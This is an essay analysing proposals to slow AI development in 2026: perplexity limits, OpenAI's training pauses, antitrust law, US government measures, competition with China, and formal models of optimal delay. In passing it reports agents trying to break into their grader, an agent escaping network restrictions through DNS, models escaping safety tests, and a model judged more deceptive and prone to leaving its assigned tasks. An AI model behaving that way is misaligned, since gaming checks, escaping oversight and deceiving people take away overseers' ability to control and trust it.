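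OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2.0 in the range Pachocki gives.

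He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits could follow.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the proposal in broader terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if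 it were vastly beyond their understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

This is a striking position for a company trying to build superintelligence, but the essay doesn't specify a figure or who would enforce it. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Pachocki's version is more specific but also leaves the companies to agree on the number.

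Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists examples along with each model's score on Anthropic's index of general capability:

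| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The second drawback is that companies can easily game the number by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. A company near the limit might, for example, use less training material that resembles the test, so that its model scored worse on the test while improving at everything else. The third drawback is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face accident, which tried to break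 into their grader, illustrate what can go wrong when models learn to pursue high scores.

Companies would also have trouble comparing their figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, according to Kaplan. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. If one company used 30% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.76 would become about 0.58 with no difference in ability. A shared test scored per character instead of per token would solve this problem, but companies could still prepare their models for it.

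Even a limit that companies followed honestly would only partly slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capability of downloadable models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as that of the best such models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap on perplexity, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Those companies would also move money and staff into work the cap didn't restrict, so the delay could be shorter.

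A limit on perplexity would still have an advantage over the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty, because it would take better pretraining methods into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes someone at the evaluation organisation METR who thinks it is much better than compute alone. Developers can also use perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

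Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so their positions are closer than their exchange suggests. Both proposals would require companies to publish more about how capable their models are. Pachocki admits that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, and in the race model, knowing where competitors stand usually raises the risk unless the companies also agree to be more careful.

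### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI also halted some of its own work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model's development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the Hugging Face accident as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré 2026) reported that it had slowed both the development and release of new models.

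By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for the model's release. But AFP reported in October that an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decipher a letter to one of Napoleon's generals, so the public had the model within three months of the first warning.

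The second halt followed an escape on 20 September. An agent meant to be looking for information got around its network restrictions by using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape.

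On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and testing of its latest models, and their internal use with tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon 2026) reported that the company would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again. Condon dates the first halt to July, earlier than OpenAI's August announcements. Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

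A few days later OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people gave it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed users' access to a better model by only about a month.

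Anthropic made smaller changes after its own models escaped from external safety tests. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training.

These halts count against the simple version of Vinge's argument, since a leading company stopped valuable work while its competitors continued. But OpenAI stopped only after accidents, and it decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Much of its research also continued during the halts, and its agents were still completing many research tasks in October, the month after the second halt. New methods that the agents helped develop could make up some of the lost time.

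### Antitrust law

American law makes it harder for companies to slow down together than separately. Any company may delay its own model, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise not to improve a product until rivals reach the same safety standard could look like an agreement to limit competition.

Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition is dangerous. Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown is close to this argument. An agreement on safety tests would be easier to defend than one on the pace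 of progress.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers saw the companies' public support for a slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement.

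The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must give facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The law also lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would benefit them. The September essays therefore carry fairly little legal risk for the companies. A signed agreement to stop at a particular perplexity, which Pachocki proposed two months after the lawsuit, would be much riskier.

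Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but companies might use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement.

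### What the US government did

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic did not restore until 1 July. An executive order the same month set up a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the withdrawal and the order, and concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

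Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose. They restrict transfers to foreign countries and, under American rules, some transfers to foreigners inside the United States. A company with users worldwide may find it easier to withdraw a model than to sort its customers by nationality. Officials can use export controls quickly and without a new law, but the public has little way to judge how they do so. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

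The June order kept two models from customers for 19 days. Withdrawing a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one, so there is no reason to think the order delayed superintelligence by nearly that long. The order does show that a government can enforce a decision against a leading company within its own borders, which Goertzel and other critics of relinquishment doubted. But President Trump did not want to use this power for a general slowdown. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

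On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would make part of Joy's relinquishment proposal national law. Because the president opposes even a slowdown, the bill would probably need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to become law. The ban would apply only in the United States unless other countries passed similar laws.

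OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic and Google a chance to gain on it, and a ban on one company's models gives its competitors the same chance. A national law would avoid this among American companies by binding them all equally. The remaining objection is that foreign companies could still gain on them.

The table compares the measures of 2026.

| Measure | What it delayed | For how long | Development or release? |
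|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Release only |
| OpenAI's slowdown, August | Advanced training and Astra | Public use of Astra began within three months of the first warning | Both |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Training, testing and internal tool use of its latest models | A newer model came out by November | Development only |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | About a month, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Release only |
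| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No model | None | Neither |
| Proposed perplexity limits | Nothing yet | Until monitoring improved | Would limit development |
| Sanders bill | Nothing yet | Permanently, if it became law | Would ban development |

### The lead over China

Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that the United States was leading China "by a lot". The American lead is larger in hardware than in models. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. But Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best downloadable models, most of which are Chinese,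 were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

These estimates compare publicly available models. The actual gap is larger if American companies are holding back better models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could be smaller if Chinese companies have unreleased models of their own.

Delaying a model's release reduces an American lead less than delaying its development, for example by pausing training. During a release delay, the company can still use the model for its own research, while Chinese developers have to wait before they can study or imitate it. The companies therefore probably lost some revenue but little of their technical lead from the June withdrawal and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

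Simple arithmetic shows how much time a country can gain by slowing its own AI development. Suppose the United States leads China by either three or seven months of progress at the present pace. The delay is how much later the world's best AI reaches a given level because of the slowdown, measured when China catches up.

| What the two countries do | China draws level after | Delay by then |
|---|---:|---:|
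| US stops, China continues | 3 or 7 months | 3 or 7 months |
| US halves its speed, China continues | 6 or 14 months | 3 or 7 months |
| US halves its speed, China slows by a quarter | 12 or 28 months | 6 or 14 months |

Whether the leader stops suddenly or slows down gradually, the total delay is no longer than its lead if the rival continues at full speed. After that, the rival sets the pace. The third row is plausible if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American advances, because an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. Their shortage of chips could also hold them back once they had caught up and had to make their own advances.

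The calculation assumes that AI progresses at a constant rate. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a rival could close the same gap in fewer months, and the lead might be less useful than it appears. Estimates based on benchmarks are also weak evidence of who would be first to build a system that improves itself.

The objection about China is therefore strong against a long American halt but weak against using part of the lead to slow down. In the race model with public information, a lead is what allows a team to be careful. A leader that refuses to give up any of its lead gets no safety benefit from being ahead, but one that uses it all must then choose, perhaps hurriedly, between falling behind and cutting corners.

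Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while asking China to cooperate on safety. The restrictions may lengthen the lead over China, but they may also increase the hostility that makes both sides take risks. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement to slow AI could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By these estimates, the United States could gain about three to seven months by acting alone, or perhaps a year if China slowed somewhat as a result. A two-year delay would probably require the Chinese government to hold back its own companies as well.

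## How much delay is worth

The United States acting alone could probably delay the most advanced AI by three to seven months, while a treaty might delay it by decades. Estimates of how long to wait, based on simple models, range from no time to millions of years, mainly because the modellers count different people's interests and make different guesses about how fast AI can become safer.

### Bostrom's case for speed

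In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares building it to a risky operation for otherwise fatal heart disease. Going without superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence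 added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, but people who die in the meantime miss the chance of a very long life. Let *p*₀ be the risk from an immediate launch, *r* the rate at which that risk falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

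*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. A 10% yearly fall in risk makes *r* about 0.105, so with an initial risk of 20% the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
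| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14 years in the top right corner. A reader who recalculated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong found that it should be about 31.)

Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. With no safety progress, launching immediately maximises life expectancy even at a risk of 95%.

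Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. In the case that gave eight months, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. Adding a realistic reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 1.1 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the actual system. In his later scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that point, 25% a year for the following year, and then much more slowly. The best pause at that stage is usually 1.3 years or less. In many of these scenarios, it is also worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

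Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people every year. This gives the right life expectancy, but the real death rate is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people's deaths are decades away. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the model makes that harm look about three times as large as it is. If the death rate is 1%, which allows for some ageing of the present population, the same formula gives a best delay of almost nine years instead of eight months.

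### Objections to counting only existing people

Many of Bostrom's critics object that he leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that a moral view that leaves out future generations may be one part of a more plausible view, but that he does not regard it as correct, all things considered. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

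Another critic, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For instance, they want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. That answers only part of the objection, because the wish for humanity to continue favours caution, and there is no obvious matching reason to hurry.

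Even a weak wish of this kind greatly lengthens the delay. The reader who found the error also worked out how long people should wait if they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. People would expect to live 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%. In his model, existing people lose fairly little by waiting much longer than is best for them.

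Some commenters doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only 1% of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 25%. Even a 25% risk would leave the other 99% worse off, because they would share the danger and gain nothing.

Others thought medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch.

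The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of extinction. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since surgeons need the patient's permission. In reply to a similar comment, Bostrom said that analyzing the trade-offs can help people choose, whoever makes the final decision.

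### Future generations and economic growth

Bostrom's best-known earlier work on the subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses many possible lives, but never reaching that stage loses all of them. He calculated that, because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should try to make technological development as safe as possible, rather than as fast as possible.

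Bostrom used the 10 million years to compare two losses, not to propose waiting that long. His comparison leaves out other things that could go wrong during the delay. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance each year of some other existential catastrophe, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving 700 years. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, this risk is the main drawback of waiting, and the lost years hardly matter.

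The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year people use it, and they can stop whenever they like. If a year of life is worth *v* years of average consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain is larger than 1% × *v*, so people should stop when *v* reaches 10.

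Jones starts with *v* at 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), *v* reaches 10 after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4%.

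People will accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, as Bostrom notes in summarising Jones's results. They are then risking years of life to gain more years of life, which do not lose their value as people get richer. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. But Jones's example leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer over time, so it can't be used to work out how long to wait for safety research.

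### A rule for the best delay

A simple rule combines safety progress with the other dangers of waiting. Let *p*(*T*) be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives after a delay of *T* years. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a different existential catastrophe, or of permanent stagnation, during the delay. Humanity's chance of avoiding both is

(1 − *p*(*T*)) × *e*^(−*hT*).

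Taking the logarithm and differentiating shows that this chance keeps rising as long as

−*p*′(*T*) / (1 − *p*(*T*)) > *h*.

The left side is the rate at which AI risk is falling, divided by the chance that a launch would succeed now. Waiting is worthwhile until this ratio drops to *h*. Binder (2021) derived the same condition in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

Suppose that *p*(*T*) = 0.05 + 0.15*e*^(−*T*/5). The risk from AI starts at 20%, so an immediate launch has an 80% chance of success. The risk falls quickly at first and never goes below 5%. The table gives the best delay for different values of *h*.

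| Other risk per year (*h*) | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 17 years | 5.5% | 93% |
| 0.3% | 12 years | 6.4% | 90% |
| 1% | 6 years | 9.5% | 85% |
| 2% | 2.8 years | 14% | 82% |

At the start, AI risk is falling by three percentage points a year, which is 3.75% of the 80% chance of success. If *h* is above 3.75%, any delay makes things worse. Waiting too long can also be worse than not waiting at all. With *h* at 2%, a 12-year delay leaves a 74% chance of success, compared with 80% without delay.

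Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) add up to a risk of roughly 9% over the next century from everything except AI, or about 0.1% a year. A risk that low would favour a long delay. But Ord's figures are personal judgements, and the curve for *p*(*T*) is invented.

The rule can also count the deaths of existing people as a yearly loss from waiting. Suppose that only existing people count, and that superintelligence would let the survivors live for a very long time. The 0.75% who die each year are then added to *h*. With *h* at 0.3%, the total loss is 1.05% a year, and the best delay falls from 12 years to about 6. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the best delay would be a little over one year. If the interests of existing people make up only a tenth of what is at stake, the added loss is about 0.075% a year and the best delay is about 11 years.

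Delay would cause no extra deaths if superintelligence wouldn't extend anyone's life. If it would, giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case against delay. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and many of them would not live to see a late one.

### Risks that grow with time and risks of the transition

The rule depends on distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable situation, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals, and it accumulates as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from the change that ends the situation, and hurrying does not reduce it. In the formula, *h* is a state risk and *p* is a transition risk. Waiting increases the total state risk, but it reduces the transition risk only if people use the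 time to prepare.

Binder works through a case in which the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the state risk, *h*, is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when the transition risk has dropped to *h* / (*h* + 0.1), or about 1%. A government that thinks mainly of its own survival would launch much earlier. If it saw a 1% chance each year that an enemy would destroy it, it would accept a transition risk of about 9%.

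Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that AI itself creates both kinds of risk. Models already in use pose a state risk, because they have more chances to do harm the longer people use them. Training a stronger model with unknown properties poses a step risk, which depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. Slowing development therefore spreads the same steps over more months and adds to the state risk. A pause stops the step risk for as long as it lasts, but the state risk from models already in use continues.

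This affects when a pause is most useful. Early on, existing AI is less dangerous, but researchers have only weaker systems to study. Later, they can learn faster, but misuse of powerful AI makes each year of waiting more dangerous. Suppose that a late pause reduces AI risk five times as fast, so that *p*(*T*) = 0.05 + 0.15*e*^(−*T*), but raises *h* to 2%. The best pause then lasts about two years and gives an 89% chance of success. An early pause with *h* at 0.3% gives a 90% chance after 12 years.

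These figures support Bostrom's preference for a late pause, but they assume that no catastrophe happens before it. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and training, before any release. A much more capable system might cause a catastrophe at that stage. Gan similarly points out that a late pause cannot undo an earlier violation of a limit on monthly risk. A late pause also requires the leading developer to be far enough ahead to stop, and rushing to reach that point may bring its rivals along with it.

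### When waiting makes AI safer

All these calculations assume that *p* falls during a delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, illustrates what that takes with an expedition through a dark cave partly covered with slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to find it, and the restraint to stand still until the way is clear. The lamp stands for progress in safety, the flashlight for the ability to evaluate risks, and the restraint for holding back more capable AI.

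A pause only restrains AI development. Carlsmith calls a global pause a "waystation" because people would still need a plan for what comes next. They could work on ways to control AI's goals or understand its internal workings. MIRI's leaders hope that people with enhanced intelligence could eventually solve the problem. Others would use AI that falls short of superintelligence to do safety research.

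Governments also need time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another. Warning signs can speed this up. The Hugging Face accident, for example, brought about most of the industry's support for a slower pace within a few months. But if all development stopped, researchers would see fewer new warning signs, because they would have no stronger models to test. Bostrom also worries that pausing too early will look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept a later pause.

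A pause can also raise *p*, for example by creating an overhang, the unused hardware and knowledge that build up while it lasts. Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. If effective compute kept growing thirtyfold a year, the first run after the ban could use up to 900 times as much as the last one before it. Society would have had no experience with the systems in between.

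Under a real ban, companies would probably spend less on chips, so the jump would be smaller. An advocate of a pause replied to Bostrom that a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps when the pause ended, though impatient companies and rival states would press them to move faster.

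If an overhang added one percentage point to the risk from AI for every year of waiting in the example above, the best delay under the rule at *h* = 0.3% would fall from 12 years to a little over 4. At about 2.8 points a year, no delay would be worthwhile.

The wrong people may also be in charge when the pause ends. If only careful developers stop, less careful ones catch up and build the first superintelligence. If a ban exempts national security, work moves to military projects, which may be more secretive and more focused on weapons. A long pause leaves the final decision to whoever governs years later, and nobody can predict whether they will be wiser or more reckless than today's leaders.

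Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new enforcement authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose rival is six months behind, and finds that the leader can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. The model uses a 12-month catch-up time as one of its targets, so this result is not independent evidence of how long a real rival would take.

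A pause imposed by a government can last longer, and an international one longer still, but both are more likely to become permanent. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. A single body that controlled the timing everywhere could therefore keep postponing the launch, which would be a form of lock-in. The chance that a pause never ends is part of *h*, so the best length for a delay depends partly on who enforces it.

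### Choosing what to delay

The calculations so far have treated technology as a single thing that people can speed up or slow down. Under differential technological development, people choose which technologies to delay. They can delay capability research while going ahead with safety research, defences against engineered diseases and methods of verification.

In the example above, with *h* at 2%, the best delay is 2.8 years and the chance of success is 82%. If safety research works twice as fast, so that *p*(*T*) = 0.05 + 0.15*e*^(−*T*/2.5), the best delay is 3 years and the chance of success rises to 85%, because each year of waiting achieves more. Better defences against pandemics and nuclear war that cut *h* to 1% also raise the chance to 85%, but the best delay is then 6 years, because waiting is less dangerous.

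Gan applies the same idea to the computing power of a single AI company. The scenario uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the group's example, the chance of losing control of AI during that period is 75%. At full speed, the company uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers.

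In Gan's main plan, the company first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the original development path, starting late. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it has four times as much. It can then follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. No stage of development arrives more than a year late, which is about how long the group thinks a rival would need to catch up.

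If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. In that version of the plan, customers lose all the value of the company's services in the first two years and 13% over five years, which few companies would accept voluntarily. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

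A pause that moved all research compute to serving customers would be much less useful. The company would learn nothing about safety, existing models would remain in use, and the same dangerous steps would still lie ahead. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, when it moved resources from advanced training to safety, was closer to the kind of pause that is more useful in Gan's model.

Speeding up a protective technology can have bad effects too. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers promoting brain emulation so that it arrives before other forms of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, this is a worse idea the more one worries that emulation research will lead to AI modelled on the brain, or that humanity will have to survive a second transition when AI arrives later.

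Safety techniques can backfire as well. Suppose a new method reduces the risk of a launch from 12% to 8%. In Binder's example, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%, but the threatened government is willing to launch at 9%. The government would have waited without the new method, but now it launches, and the world faces a risk that waiting could have reduced much further. Binder concludes that publishing safety methods may not always reduce existential risk. Restrictions on capability research would make such a launch less likely, because a government could not launch a system that nobody had built.

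The biggest unknown in Gan's scenario is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If they used all the company's compute, each halving would take about three months at the assumed productivity, and the whole job would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting the permitted year of delay. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not keep the danger within the limit and finish on time, however it divided its compute.
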